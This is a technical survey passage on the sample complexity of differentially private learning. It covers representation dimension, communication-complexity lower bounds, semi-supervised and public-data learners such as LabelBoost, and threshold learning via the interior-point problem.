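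**From a learner to a representation.** Suppose a purely private learner with n examples has error at most 1/4 with probability at least 1/2. For each target and distribution there is then a dataset on which it outputs a good hypothesis with probability at least 1/2. Now give it a dummy dataset, n copies of one arbitrary record. By group privacy, it still outputs a good hypothesis with probability at least e^(−εn)/2. Run it on the dummy dataset 2 ln(4) · e^(εn) times and collect the outputs. The chance that none of them is good is at most 1/4, so this collection is a probabilistic representation. Hence RepDim(C) ≤ εn + ln(2 ln 4), and

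n ≥ (RepDim(C) − 1.02)/ε.

The dummy dataset contains no information about the target, so n real examples can make a purely private learner at most e^(εn) times more likely to produce a good output than it would be without data. The examples only help it choose among hypotheses it could have produced anyway.

To make the lower bound depend on α, Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer put probability 1 − 4α on one fixed point. The sample then differs from a dummy dataset in only about 8αn records, so group privacy is needed only for that many changes. The upper and lower bounds together show that RepDim(C)/(αε) examples are necessary and sufficient, up to constants, a factor of order log(1/α) and the dependence on β.

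The lower bound also covers approximate privacy if δ is at most e^(−8αεn)(1 − e^(−ε))/8. With n = 1,000, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, this limit is about 10^(−175). For the usual values of δ, a little below 1/n, the proof gives no lower bound, because a δ of that size can exceed all the small probabilities the proof relies on.

The random sets can handle infinite domains. For point functions on the whole numbers, an infinite sequence of coin flips defines each hypothesis, and a constant number of examples is still enough. The learner then has uncountably many possible outputs, and *Differentially Private Release and Learning of Threshold Functions* (2015) proves that this is unavoidable. If the possible outputs were countable, some finite set of them would have almost all the probability on the dummy dataset. That set would have to contain a good hypothesis for every target, which no finite set can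 do on an infinite domain.

### One message from Alice to Bob

After the characterisation, Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer still did not know of a class whose representation dimension is much larger than its VC dimension. Thresholds were the natural candidate. Beimel, Brenner and colleagues had shown that an improper learner for thresholds with far fewer than log T examples would have to output functions that switch between 0 and 1 a number of times comparable to a power of T. They had also shown that adding independent noise at every point, which works for point functions, could not produce such a learner. Neither result ruled out other methods.

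Feldman and Xiao answered the question in *Sample Complexity Bounds on Differentially Private Learning via Communication Complexity* (2015, first presented in 2014) by translating it into a communication problem. Alice holds a concept c from C, Bob holds a point x, and they share random bits. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must then output c(x) with probability at least 2/3. Feldman and Xiao proved that the minimum message length, in bits, equals RepDim(C) up to constant factors.

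We can turn a protocol into a representation by fixing the shared random bits. Each message Alice might send then determines a function, which gives Bob's answer to every possible x. A protocol with k-bit messages thus gives a set of at most 2^k hypotheses for each setting of the random bits. If the protocol is right with probability at least 15/16 on every input, then for any distribution on x, the function determined by Alice's actual message has error at most 1/16 on average over the random bits. Its error is therefore at most 1/4 with probability at least 3/4 over those bits.

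For the other direction, it is enough to find a protocol for each known joint distribution of c and x, by a theorem of Andrew Yao. Alice and Bob use the shared bits to draw the same hypothesis set. Alice knows c, so she knows how x is distributed given c. She looks for a hypothesis in the set that is accurate for that distribution and sends its index, which takes about log2 |H| bits. Bob applies the hypothesis to x and errs with probability at most 7/16. Repeating the protocol reduces the error.

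For point functions, Bob has to find out whether his x equals Alice's j, where both are strings of bits. The shared randomness selects two random subsets of the bit positions, and for each subset Alice sends Bob the parity of her string, meaning whether it has an odd or even number of 1s there. Bob answers "equal" if both parities match those of his own string. He is always right if x = j and wrong with probability 1/4 otherwise, so two bits are enough for strings of any length. Each function in the corresponding hypothesis set is 1 on about a quarter of the domain, so it has the many 1s that Beimel, Brenner and colleagues had shown to be necessary.

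### The Littlestone dimension as a lower bound

Feldman and Xiao used the translation to prove that the number of examples needed under pure privacy is at least proportional to the Littlestone dimension. They started from a problem called augmented index. Alice has a string of d random bits and sends Bob a message. Bob has a position i and the first i − 1 of Alice's bits, and must find the i-th bit. If he succeeds with probability at least 1 − η for every i, then given the message and the earlier bits, his uncertainty about each bit is at most H(η) = η log2(1/η) + (1 − η) log2(1/(1 − η)) bits. Adding these up, the message leaves him with at most d · H(η) bits of uncertainty about the whole string. Since a message of k bits removes at most k of the original d bits of uncertainty, k ≥ (1 − H(η))d. For η = 0.1, Alice has to send more than d/2 bits.

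A mistake tree reduces augmented index to evaluating a concept. Let C have Littlestone dimension d, and take a complete mistake tree of depth d for C. Alice reads her string as directions from the root to a leaf and picks a concept that labels the points on this path with the bits of her string. Bob follows his i − 1 bits from the root to a node and takes the point there. Alice's concept labels that point with her i-th bit. Any protocol that lets Bob evaluate concepts in C therefore solves augmented index, so its messages must have length of order d.

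The Littlestone dimension of thresholds on T points is about log2 T, so every purely private learner for them, proper or improper, needs on the order of log T examples. The 2008 learner is therefore optimal for this class up to constant factors, and the sample complexity of purely private learning can exceed the VC dimension by any amount.

The bound is also useful for richer classes, such as linear classifiers on d features of b bits. Feldman and Xiao show that their Littlestone dimension is at least b · d(d − 1)/2. With ten features of 16 bits, that is 720, compared with the limit of about 1,740 on log2 |C| from 2008. Since the VC dimension is d + 1, pure privacy multiplies the number of examples needed to learn these classifiers by at least order d · b.

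### Lines, and the gap above the Littlestone dimension

The Littlestone dimension doesn't give the exact number of examples either. Let p be a prime number, and let the domain be all pairs (x, y) of numbers from 0 to p − 1. Each concept is a line, equal to 1 on the pairs with y = ax + b modulo p and 0 elsewhere, so there are p² concepts. An online learner can predict 0 on every new point until it has made two mistakes. Each mistake reveals a point on the line, and two points determine the line, so the Littlestone dimension is 2.

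Feldman and Xiao proved, however, that Alice must send at least log2 p − 7 bits if Bob may err with probability at most 1/5. In their proof, Bob must distinguish a random point on Alice's line from a random point of the whole domain, which almost never lies on the line. If Alice's message is much shorter than log2 p bits, it typically leaves many more than p lines possible. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so the points on that many lines are spread almost evenly over the domain. A random point on Alice's line then looks to Bob like a random point of the domain.

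Pure privacy therefore requires order log p examples for a class with Littlestone dimension 2. This is the same order as log |C|, so the 2008 learner is optimal for lines as well. Under approximate privacy, Feldman and Xiao gave a learner whose number of examples does not depend on p. It splits the sample into blocks, finds a line through two different points labeled 1 in each block, and outputs the most common line if a noisy check shows that enough blocks agree. The number of examples it needs includes an extra factor of log(1/δ).

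The following table treats α, β and ε as constants.

| Class | VC dimension | Littlestone dimension | log2 of the class size | Examples under pure privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points on T values | 1 | 1 | log2 T | constant |
| Thresholds on T values | 1 | about log2 T | about log2 T | order log T |
| Lines modulo p | 2 | 2 | 2 log2 p | order log p |
| Linear classifiers, d features of b bits | d + 1 | at least b·d(d − 1)/2 | order d²(b + log d) | at least order b·d², at most order d²(b + log d) |

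Up to constant factors, the representation dimension always lies between the Littlestone dimension and log |C|. It can be far larger than the Littlestone dimension, as it is for lines, and far smaller than log |C|, as it is for points. It determines the sample complexity of pure privacy for every class, including in the agnostic setting up to an additional term of order 1/α². Unlike the VC dimension, it does not come from a pattern in the class, such as a shattered set or a tree. Calculating it requires finding the best random hypothesis set or proving that a short message cannot exist.

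## 2013 to 2019: the VC dimension is enough for the labelled examples

Under pure privacy, a learner for thresholds on T values needs on the order of log T examples, although the VC dimension is 1. It needs this many because the distribution of the points is unknown. If we knew the distribution in advance, we could sort the thresholds into 50 groups by the share of the population that they label 1 (0% to 2%, 2% to 4% and so on) and keep one threshold from each group. One of these 50 candidates would disagree with the true threshold on at most 2% of new points.

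With α = 0.1, β = 0.05 and ε = 0.5, a bad candidate is one with error above 10%. Under the exponential mechanism, each random example multiplies the ratio of a bad candidate's weight to this good one's by at most 1 − 0.1·0.221 + 0.02·0.284, about 0.984, on average. After 420 labelled examples, the mechanism picks a bad candidate with probability below 5%, whatever the value of T. The bound for the 2008 learner on 2^32 values was 1,139 examples.

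In practice the learner doesn't know the distribution. Chaudhuri and Hsu (2011), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Differentially Private Learning*, proposed a learner that uses a guess, a reference distribution fixed before anyone looks at the data. The number of examples it needs depends on how close the guess is to the true distribution. Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer (2014), in *Learning Privately with Labeled and Unlabeled Examples*, extracted the necessary information from unlabelled examples. In the hearing test, a clinic may have the ages of thousands of patients on file but have tested only a few hundred of them.

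### Counting only the labels

A private semi-supervised learner receives n examples from one distribution, m of them labelled by the target concept. The learner does not choose which ones. Privacy covers all n records, so changing any one person's point or label must have little effect on the output. If all n examples had labels, the same algorithm would be an ordinary private learner, so the lower bounds for pure privacy still apply to n, and only m can fall below them.

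How small can m be? Even with unlimited unlabelled data, the non-private lower bound of order d/α applies to the labelled examples, where d is the VC dimension. Beimel and colleagues proved that a private learner can come close to this. If a class has any private learner with ε = 1, it also has an (ε, δ)-private semi-supervised learner with

m of order d · log(1/(αβ)) / (αε)

labelled examples. The size of the domain, the size of the class and δ do not appear in this bound. It exceeds the non-private lower bound by a factor of order log(1/(αβ))/ε. The total number of examples is of order n/ε, where n is the sample complexity of the learner at ε = 1. In the agnostic setting, the factor 1/α in the labelled count becomes 1/α².

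They gave two generic constructions. One builds a list of candidates from synthetic points, and the other, called LabelBoost, improves an existing private learner.

### A candidate list from synthetic points

The 2008 learner could not shorten its list of candidates to one concept for each labelling of its sample, because that list changes when one record changes. The learner from synthetic points avoids the problem by making the list itself private:

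1. Turn the unlabelled examples into a private synthetic dataset, using the 2008 method of Blum and colleagues.
2. For every labelling that the class C produces on the synthetic points, put one concept with that labelling on the list.
3. Use the labelled examples and the exponential mechanism to choose a concept from the list.

The list depends on the real data only through the synthetic points, so by post-processing it causes no further privacy loss. No person contributes to both the unlabelled and the labelled examples, so changing one record affects only step 1 or only step 3, and the whole learner is purely ε-private.

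For accuracy, the list must contain a concept close to the unknown target c. It contains some concept h that agrees with c on every synthetic point. This h rarely disagrees with c on real points if the synthetic data preserve the share of points on which any two concepts in C disagree. The learner therefore builds the synthetic data for the class of disagreement sets, each the set of points on which two concepts in C disagree, instead of for C. For thresholds, these sets are intervals. In general, the class has VC dimension at most 10d, because m points have at most (em/d)^(2d) disagreement patterns, which is less than 2^m once m reaches 10d.

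The number of unlabelled examples matches the 2008 bound for synthetic data up to constants. The theorem's labelled count lacks the factor log |X|, so it is of order d·log(1/α)/(α³ε) + log(1/β)/(αε). Under pure privacy, no generic construction can avoid the product d·log |X| in the unlabelled count, because Feldman and Xiao proved that linear classifiers need that many examples.

The factor 1/α³ in the number of labelled examples comes from a loose bound on the number of candidates. The proof uses 2^k for k synthetic points, where k is of order d·log(1/α)/α². By the Sauer–Shelah bound there are at most (ek/d)^d candidates, and the logarithm of this number is only of order d·log(1/α). With this bound, a calculation like the one for the 50 thresholds reduces the number of labelled examples to order (d·log(1/α) + log(1/β))/(αε).

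### LabelBoost

LabelBoost starts from a private learner A that needs n labelled examples. It uses a small labelled set S to label a much larger set, and then runs A on the result. One round works as follows:

1. Take a batch T of unlabelled examples, and keep a random hundredth of S and a random hundredth of T.
2. List one concept for every labelling that C produces on the remaining points of S and T.
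3. With the exponential mechanism at ε = 1, choose a concept h from the list that makes few mistakes on S.
4. Give every point in S and T the label that h assigns to it, including the points that already had a label. Together they form the new S.

The rounds end when S has at least 300n examples. LabelBoost then keeps a random 1/300 of S, draws n examples from it with replacement, and runs A on them. Training a learner on its own predictions is a long-standing technique in non-private learning, where it is called self-training.

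A set of s labelled examples is enough to choose reliably among about β·e^(αs/2) candidates, and s + t points have at most (e(s + t)/d)^d labellings. The batch can therefore contain up to about (β/e)·d·e^(αs/(2d)) points. With d = 1, α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, 300 labelled examples are enough for a batch of about 60,000, and 400 for nearly 9 million. The labelled set grows so fast that LabelBoost needs only order log* n rounds.

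**Privacy.** LabelBoost never releases the concept h. It only passes the relabelled data to the next step, which is itself private. In the hearing test, suppose a 30-year-old again replaces the 41-year-old. On the old list, the thresholds 25 and 41 both label the other five people the same way, with 1 for those aged 12 and 25 and 0 for the rest. On the new list, the thresholds 25 and 30 give those five people the same labels. Whichever of these thresholds the mechanism picks, the relabelled datasets differ in at most the record of the person who was replaced.

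In general, each labelling of the unchanged points corresponds to one or two concepts on each list. Changing one record changes the number of mistakes of corresponding concepts by at most 1, and the lists may differ in length by a factor of up to 2. Together these effects change the probability of each labelling by a factor of at most 4e, which is less than e³. An (ε, δ)-private algorithm run on the relabelled data is therefore (ε + 3, 4eδ)-private with respect to the original data.

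Each round discards 99% of its examples because ε would otherwise grow by 3 per round. Treat everything after a given round as one algorithm, and suppose it is private with ε = 1. Putting the round in front of it raises ε to 4, and running the combined algorithm on a secret random hundredth of the data lowers ε to ln(1 + (e⁴ − 1)/100), about 0.43. The total therefore stays within 1 however many rounds there are. Given a (1, δ)-private learner A, LabelBoost is (1, 41δ)-private, and if A is purely private or proper, so is the result.

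Each round of LabelBoost trains on the labels from the previous round, so errors add up. The algorithm halves the permitted error in every round, which keeps the sum below α. The final run of A adds at most 10α, so the total error is at most 11α.

The proof uses very large constants. The labelled set must start with 96,000·d·ln(2240/(αβ))/α examples, and the unlabelled set must contain 90,000n. For a final error of 10% with probability 95%, a class of VC dimension 1 needs about 170 million labelled examples at ε = 1. The 2008 learner for thresholds, which uses only labelled examples, needs fewer than that unless the points are longer than roughly ten million bits. The theorem describes how the number of labelled examples grows, but with these constants it does not reduce that number on realistic domains.

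### What the two constructions give for thresholds

LabelBoost changes the total number of examples A needs by at most a constant factor. Combined with the 2008 learner, it needs order log |C| unlabelled examples, which is never more than the order d·log |X| that the synthetic-points learner needs. Combined with the learner based on the representation dimension, it gives every class a purely private learner whose number of labelled examples scales with the VC dimension and number of unlabelled examples with the representation dimension. Lines modulo p, for example, need order log p points but only a constant number of labels.

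For thresholds, Maria-Florina Balcan and Vitaly Feldman had already reached a constant number of labels in 2013, with pure privacy and order log T unlabelled examples. Unlike the constructions here, their learner chose which examples to label. Approximate privacy can reduce the number of unlabelled examples because it allows a better method for generating synthetic data. With the method known in 2014, Beimel and colleagues needed about 8^(log* T). Ignoring constants, this is less than log T only when the points have more than about 4,000 bits.

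The number of examples private learners need for thresholds has since fallen to about log* T. *Private Component-by-Component Learning* (Karni and Tsfadia, 2026) describes the underlying algorithm and uses LabelBoost in a new way, to make data fit a concept class again after an approximate step. The table treats α, β, ε and δ as constants.

| Learner for thresholds on T values | Privacy | Labelled examples | Unlabelled examples |
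|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 learner | pure | order log T | none |
| Synthetic points | pure | constant | order log T |
| LabelBoost with the 2008 learner | pure | constant | order log T |
| Synthetic points, method of 2014 | approximate | constant | about 8^(log* T) |
| LabelBoost with a recent threshold learner | approximate | constant | about log* T |

### Choosing whom to label

The labelled count still contains the factor 1/ε, because LabelBoost reaches a small ε by running with ε = 1 on a random part of its data and discarding the rest, including its labels. An active learner starts with unlabelled examples and chooses which labels to request, so it can discard examples before anyone labels them.

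Let A be a semi-supervised learner with privacy parameter 1 that needs n examples, m of them labelled. Beimel and colleagues collect a pool of about 10.4n/ε unlabelled examples, choose n of them at random, request labels for m of those, and run A. The constant 10.4 is 3 + e², rounded. The square appears because changing which examples are in the random subset can alter two of the records that A receives, one through its point and one through its label. Amplification by subsampling lowers the privacy parameter from 1 to ε. A smaller ε requires a larger pool but no more labels, so m stays at order d·log(1/(αβ))/α, which does not depend on ε or δ.

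This works only if the choice of people remains secret. In a study of a new disease, a label may require a medical test, and the people tested know that the learner selected them, as may an observer at the test site. Beimel and colleagues therefore also defined a stronger guarantee, transcript privacy, which protects the list of requested labels together with the final hypothesis. Their subsampling method does not satisfy it, but any private semi-supervised learner does, because it has no control over who gets a label.

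Transcript privacy removes the main advantage of active learning. Without privacy, an active learner finds a threshold by binary search with order log(1/α) labels, but with transcript privacy it needs order 1/α. In the proof, the true threshold lies at a random place in a region that holds a share 8α of the population. The learner must request at least one label from this region, since otherwise it can only guess where the threshold is. About 8αn of the n people are in the region, so a typical one of them receives a request with probability at least of order 1/(αn). Privacy limits how much this probability can change when that person's record is swapped with the record of a random member of the pool, so random members must also receive requests with probability at least of order 1/(αn). Over n people, this adds up to at least order 1/α requests.

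### Public examples from the same distribution

Some people allow unrestricted use of their data, for example by selling it to a company. If their records come from the same distribution as the private ones, a learner can use them instead of synthetic points to find out where the data lie. Beimel and colleagues introduced this model, called semi-private learning, in their work on synthetic data. Alon, Bassily and Moran determined how many public examples it requires in the agnostic setting in *Limits of Private Learning with Access to Public Data* (2019).

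Their learner takes unlabelled public points, lists one concept for every labelling that C produces on them, and runs the exponential mechanism on the private labelled examples. The list does not depend on private data, so the learner is purely ε-private. It needs

- public unlabelled examples: order (d·log(1/α) + log(1/β))/α;
- private labelled examples: order (d·log(1/α) + log(1/β)) · max(1/α², 1/(αε)).

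The domain can be infinite. For ε at least α, the number of private examples needed matches the number needed without privacy, up to logarithmic factors. The saving is in the public data, since a learner with order d/α² labelled public examples could ignore the private ones.

An obvious proof would estimate, for every pair of concepts, the probability that they disagree on a new point, and this takes order d/α² public points. Alon and colleagues noticed that the list needs less. It is good enough if no two concepts that disagree on more than a share α of the population agree on all the public points. A pair like that would have to escape detection at every single point, as a bad concept must when it fits a whole sample in the realizable setting. The probability that any such pair exists among p public points is at most

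2(2ep/d)^(2d) · e^(−αp/4),

which is small once p is of order d·log(1/α)/α.

For thresholds with α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, we can allow an error of 0.05 for the list and 0.05 for the selection. The formula then gives about 1,820 public points. With the explicit constants of the 2008 learner and ε = 0.5, the selection needs about 22,700 private labelled examples. These numbers hold for any ordered domain, including the real line. The 2008 learner alone needs fewer private examples on domains of up to about 2^66 values, for example 11,954 on 2^32 values.

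### Why about 1/α public examples are necessary

Could a handful of public examples be enough? Alon and colleagues showed that a learner with very few of them would yield a learner that needs none. Suppose a semi-private agnostic learner reaches excess error α with p public examples. We can build a fully private learner from it by mixing the real data with artificial examples whose labels are coin flips:

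1. Fill each place in the private sample with a real example with probability 1/(100p), and with an artificial one otherwise.
2. Fill the public sample with artificial examples only.
3. Run the semi-private learner on these two samples.

The private sample comes from a mixture in which a share 1/(100p) of the examples is real and the rest are artificial. A public sample from this mixture would contain no real example with probability at least 99%, so replacing it with a purely artificial one hardly affects the learner's success. The output h has excess error at most α on the mixture. Every hypothesis is wrong on half of the artificial examples, so all the excess comes from the real ones. If some concept in C labels the real data perfectly, h therefore has error at most 100pα on the real distribution.

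If p were below 1/(1600α), the real error would be below 1/16 without any public data. For a class of infinite Littlestone dimension, such as thresholds on the real line, a theorem from 2018 rules out private learners with error 1/16 for the usual small values of δ. Every semi-private agnostic learner for such a class therefore needs at least 1/(1600α) public examples, even if those examples are labelled. For thresholds, this matches the construction up to a factor of log(1/α). The lower bound doesn't grow with the VC dimension, so the gap is larger for classes of higher VC dimension.

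Under pure privacy, the same reduction shows that either a class has a purely private learner and needs no public examples, or every purely private learner with public data needs order 1/α public examples. The proof uses a boosting method that turns a purely private learner with constant error into one with any desired error. In 2019, no one knew how to boost this way under approximate privacy while keeping δ small enough. The later theorem that finite Littlestone dimension suffices for approximate privacy closes this gap, since it gives a learner without public data for every class that the lower bound does not cover.

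### Protecting only the labels

In some applications the points are already public, and only the labels are sensitive. For example, anyone may know that a 41-year-old took a hearing test, but the result is confidential. A label-private learner must satisfy the definition of differential privacy for every fixed list of points when one label changes. This guarantee is weaker than that of semi-private learning, which also protects the points in the private sample.

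Chaudhuri and Hsu credit a 2006 paper with an upper bound for label privacy and proved a lower bound themselves, in terms of a geometric measure called the doubling dimension. Beimel and colleagues showed that the VC dimension is the right measure. Their learner uses the points in one part of the sample, without their labels, to list one concept per labelling, and then selects a concept with the exponential mechanism on the rest. It needs at most

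(768/(α²ε)) · (d·ln(64/α) + 2·ln(8/β))

examples. For constant α, β and ε, this is the same order as learning without privacy. The factor 1/α² again results from allowing 2^k candidates for k points, and the Sauer–Shelah count reduces it to 1/α, up to a logarithm.

This learner searches through all labellings, which can take exponential time. *Model-Agnostic Private Learning via Stability* (2018) gave an efficient construction for both the realizable and the agnostic setting, but it needs more examples, about √(d/α) times the non-private optimum. *On Theoretical Limits of Learning with Label Differential Privacy* (2025) studies smooth prediction rules that no fixed number of parameters can describe. It gives lower bounds on the error both when a trusted party holds all the labels and when each person randomises their own label before sending it.

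## 2013 to 2025: thresholds and halfspaces under approximate privacy

Under pure privacy, every proper learner for point functions on T values needs on the order of log T examples. Under approximate privacy, which allows a small δ, there is a proper learner whose number of examples does not depend on T.

### Point functions: release a value only when it is far ahead

Beimel and colleagues gave this learner in 2013, using a test that Adam Smith and Abhradeep Thakurta had developed. In the convention where one record replaces another, it works as follows:

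1. For each point j, count how often the example (j, 1) occurs in the sample.
2. Compute the lead of the most frequent point over the runner-up, and add Laplace noise of scale 2/ε. This is random noise whose size exceeds s with probability e^(−εs/2).
3. If the noisy lead is at least (2/ε)·ln(1/δ), output the point function at the most frequent point. Otherwise, output a random point function.

Replacing one record changes the lead by at most 2, so it changes the probability of passing the test by a factor of at most e^ε. The most frequent point can change only if the lead is at most 2, and in that case the test passes with probability below δ (for ε up to ln 2).

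In a sample labelled by a point function, only the target point can have label 1, so the target's lead equals its count. If the target has probability above α, its count passes the threshold once the sample is large enough. If it is rarer, almost any point function on a large domain is accurate enough. The learner therefore needs on the order of log(1/(βδ))/(αε) examples. With α = 0.1, β = 0.05, ε = 0.5 and δ = 10^(−6), about 850 examples are enough. The 2008 learner needs 1,139 on a domain of 2^32 points, and more on larger domains.

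The packing argument fails here because approximate privacy allows an event to have probability zero on one dataset and positive probability on another. On a dataset of n copies of (1, 1), the test can never release the point 2, because 2 does not occur there. Under pure privacy, it could then never release 2 on any dataset. With δ > 0, the probability of releasing 2 can rise from zero to about δ with the first copy of (2, 1), then grow by a factor of up to e^ε with each further copy. It takes about ln(1/δ)/ε copies to bring it close to 1.

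A stable histogram applies the same idea to all values at once. It adds noise to the count of each value that occurs in the data and publishes only the values whose noisy count passes a threshold of order log(1/δ)/ε.

Beimel and colleagues introduced the choosing mechanism for cases where several candidates are about equally good, so none has a lead. It first tests whether the best score is high, then runs the exponential mechanism on the candidates with a score of at least 1. Every candidate must score zero on the empty dataset, and each added record must raise the scores of at most k candidates, by 1 each. At most kn candidates therefore remain for a dataset of n records, however many there were at the start.

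### Thresholds and the interior-point problem

Neither tool can find a threshold directly. In the hearing test, the 17 thresholds from 41 to 57 all fit the six people perfectly, so none scores higher than the rest. A single record can also raise the score of a large part of the domain.

In *Differentially Private Release and Learning of Threshold Functions*, Mark Bun, Kobbi Nissim, Uri Stemmer and Salil Vadhan reduced the task to a simpler one, the interior-point problem. Given a list of n unlabeled numbers from an ordered domain, the algorithm must output any number between the smallest and the largest, whether or not it is in the list. Without privacy this is trivial, since any number in the list is a valid answer.

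A private algorithm that solves this problem with n records can be used to learn a threshold from n/(2α) labelled examples. The learner gives the algorithm the n/2 largest points with label 1 and the n/2 smallest points with label 0, adding copies of the end points of the domain if there are too few of either. Any threshold between the smallest and largest of these n records mislabels at most n/2 examples, a fraction α of the sample. In the hearing test with n = 2, the algorithm receives the ages 41 and 58, and any threshold from 41 to 58 makes at most one mistake. Changing one labelled example changes at most two of the records, so the privacy parameter ε doubles.

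Conversely, a proper private learner for thresholds can solve the interior-point problem. Given n unlabelled numbers, the reduction sorts them, labels the lower half 1 and the upper half 0, and adds correctly labelled copies of the domain's two end points until there are n/(3α) examples. A threshold with error at most α makes at most n/3 mistakes on these examples. A threshold outside the range of the original numbers would make n/2 mistakes, so the learner must output an interior point. The two problems therefore need the same number of examples, up to constant factors and the dependence on α. Bun and colleagues proved the same equivalence for estimating, for every t at once, the share of records that are at most t.

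### Finding the size of the target before its position

The first algorithm whose sample size grew more slowly than any fixed iterate of the logarithm predates this reduction. Beimel and colleagues noticed that learning thresholds is an example of quasi-concave optimisation. In such a problem the candidates are ordered, and whenever two candidates score at least q, so does every candidate between them. The number of examples a threshold labels correctly is a score with this property on every sample that some threshold fits.

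A noisy binary search for the best candidate would need about log T private comparisons. Their algorithm, RecConcave, instead starts by finding how long the stretch of good candidates is:

1. Consider only the lengths 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to T. Find a length 2^j such that some stretch of this length contains only good candidates, while every stretch twice as long contains a clearly worse one.
2. Divide the domain into blocks of length 8·2^j, and then do so again with the blocks shifted by half their length. In at least one of the two divisions, a single block contains all the best candidates, so it has a clear lead over the other blocks. The gap test finds it.
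3. Run the exponential mechanism on the chosen blocks. At least one in 16 of their candidates is good, so this takes a number of examples that does not depend on T.

In step 1, the algorithm chooses among about log2 T lengths, scoring each by how well it meets both conditions. This score is again quasi-concave, so RecConcave can call itself. With 2^64 candidates, the first call chooses among 65 lengths and the next among about 7. The recursion depth is at most log* T.

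Each call must distinguish candidates whose scores differ by only an eighth as much as in the call above it, so the sample grows by a factor of 8 per level. The resulting proper learner for thresholds needs about 8^(log* T) examples, whereas every purely private learner needs order log T. The constants are large. For 2^64 points, one level of recursion and the same α, β, ε and δ as before, the theorem requires several million examples, compared with 2,141 for the 2008 learner.

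### Why the domain size matters even with δ

In 2013 it was still possible that learning thresholds under approximate privacy took no more examples than learning them without privacy. Bun and colleagues ruled this out for proper learners by proving that the interior-point problem needs order log* T records. Their proof builds hard datasets recursively, and each additional record allows an exponentially larger domain.

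If the dataset is a single record that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the only interior point is the record itself. An (ε, δ)-private algorithm outputs it with probability at most (e^ε + δ)/(e^ε + 1), which is about 52.5% when ε = 0.1 and δ is negligible.

Now suppose we have a hard distribution for n records x_1, …, x_n on a domain {0, …, S − 1}. The next distribution has n + 1 records, each a number with S digits in base b = 1/δ:

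- y_0 is completely random.
- For i from 1 to n, y_i has the same first x_i digits as y_0, and its remaining digits are random.

Suppose a private algorithm finds a number y between the smallest and the largest of these, and let the count be the number of leading digits that y shares with y_0. All n + 1 records share at least their first min x_i digits, so every number between them has those digits too, and the count is at least min x_i. The count can exceed max x_i only if y also matches the digit of y_0 just after position max x_i. No other record depends on that digit, and the algorithm has to protect the record y_0, so it outputs the digit correctly with probability at most e^ε/b + δ. The count is therefore almost always between min x_i and max x_i, which makes it an interior point of the original records.

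This procedure is also private with respect to the x_i, because changing x_i changes only y_i. So an algorithm that succeeded on the larger dataset would give one that succeeds on the smaller, which we assumed to be impossible. Each step adds only about (e^ε + 1)δ to the upper bound on the success probability.

Each additional record raises the domain size from S to b^S. With δ = 0.001, b is 1,000, and the domain sizes for one, two and three records are 2, a million and 10^(3,000,000). On each of these domains, no (0.1, 0.001)-private algorithm with that many records can succeed with probability above about 54%. With n records the domain size is a tower of n exponentials, so a domain of size T requires order log* T records. This bound applies to every δ up to 1/(50n²). For thresholds it covers only proper learners, but a 2018 proof extends it to improper ones.

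### From exponential to nearly linear in log* T

The same idea run in reverse gives an algorithm. Bun and colleagues write the records in binary, pair them at random, and replace each pair with the number of leading bits its two members share, which is at most log2 T. The algorithm recursively finds an interior point z of these numbers, then uses the choosing mechanism to find a prefix of z + 1 bits that occurs in at least one record. Either the smallest or the largest number with this prefix is an interior point of the original data.

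Pairing halves the dataset at every level, so this algorithm needs about 2^(log* T) records, an improvement on 8^(log* T). If each record belonged to two pairs, the dataset would shrink by only one record per level. But one person's data would then affect two new records, and in the worst case the number of affected records could double at each level, which would cancel the gain.

*Privately Learning Thresholds: Closing the Exponential Gap* (Kaplan, Ligett and colleagues, 2020) avoided pairs altogether. Their algorithm, TreeLog, places the domain at the leaves of a binary tree, so that each inner node covers an interval. It then proceeds in five steps:

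1. Set aside the t smallest and the t largest records, where t is of order log(1/δ)/ε′ and ε′ is the privacy parameter of the level.
2. Using a special rule, choose a path from the root down to a node that covers only t of the remaining records, and discard those t.
3. Replace each other record by the level at which it leaves the path.
4. Recursively find an interior point of these levels.
5. Take the node of the path at that level. Output the left end or the right end of its interval, choosing between the two privately with the help of the records from step 1.

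The node in step 5 covers some but not all of the records. If a record lies to the left of the node's interval, the left end of the interval is an interior point, and if a record lies to the right, the right end is. Each level removes 3t records instead of halving the dataset. The path reveals a lot about the data, but the algorithm does not publish it. The special rule ensures that neighbouring datasets lead to nearly the same distribution of neighbouring lists of levels.

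Composition over the log* T levels limits each level to a privacy parameter of about ε/√(log* T). This makes t of order √(log* T)/ε, and the whole algorithm needs about (log* T)^1.5 records.

Cohen, Lyu and colleagues (2022) removed the factor √(log* T) in *Õptimal Differentially Private Learning of Thresholds and Quasi-Concave Optimization*. They observed that each level cuts slices from the data and uses each slice only once, so perhaps the privacy losses should not add up. However, one record can affect every slice. If we cut the numbers 1 to n into slices of 100, deleting the number 1 shifts every slice by one.

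They solve this by choosing the slice sizes at random. If the first slice is one record smaller after the deletion, all later slices are the same as before. In their proof, each slice that differs between two neighbouring datasets has at least a one-in-six chance of making the two runs match again. On average, only a constant number of slices differ, and more than order log(1/δ) differ with probability at most δ. The total ε therefore does not depend on the number of slices, even if the algorithm sorts the remaining data in a new order before each cut.

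A modified TreeLog with this analysis needs a number of records that is nearly linear in log* T. Yan (2025), in *An Õptimal Differentially Private PAC Learner for Concept Classes*, restates the bound with its other parameters. For the interior-point problem it is of order

log* T · log²(log* T/(βδ)) / ε,

and a threshold learner needs this number divided by α. In terms of T, the lower and upper bounds now agree up to logarithmic factors of log* T.

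For quasi-concave optimisation, Cohen and colleagues improved RecConcave's bound of 8^(log* T) to about 2^(log* T). They then proved that no private algorithm for the general problem can do better, by showing that the problem is as hard as finding an interior point under a stricter form of privacy. Learning thresholds is therefore exponentially easier, as a function of log* T, than general quasi-concave optimisation, which was the basis of the first good threshold learner.

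### Proper learners of every VC dimension

Thresholds have VC dimension 1, so their lower bound does not show whether the number of extra examples needed for privacy grows with the VC dimension. Bun and colleagues showed that it does for proper learners of some classes. In their example, the domain is all lists of k numbers from 1 to T. Each concept has k thresholds, one per coordinate, and labels a point 1 exactly when every coordinate is at most its threshold. This class has VC dimension k.

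Suppose a private algorithm can learn this class properly. Given a hard dataset of n labelled examples for a single threshold, we choose one of the k coordinates at random and put the examples there, with every other coordinate set to 1. All thresholds from 1 to T label the number 1 with a 1, so the labels remain correct. For each of the other coordinates, we draw n fresh examples from the hard distribution and embed them in the same way. The learner receives kn examples and outputs k thresholds.

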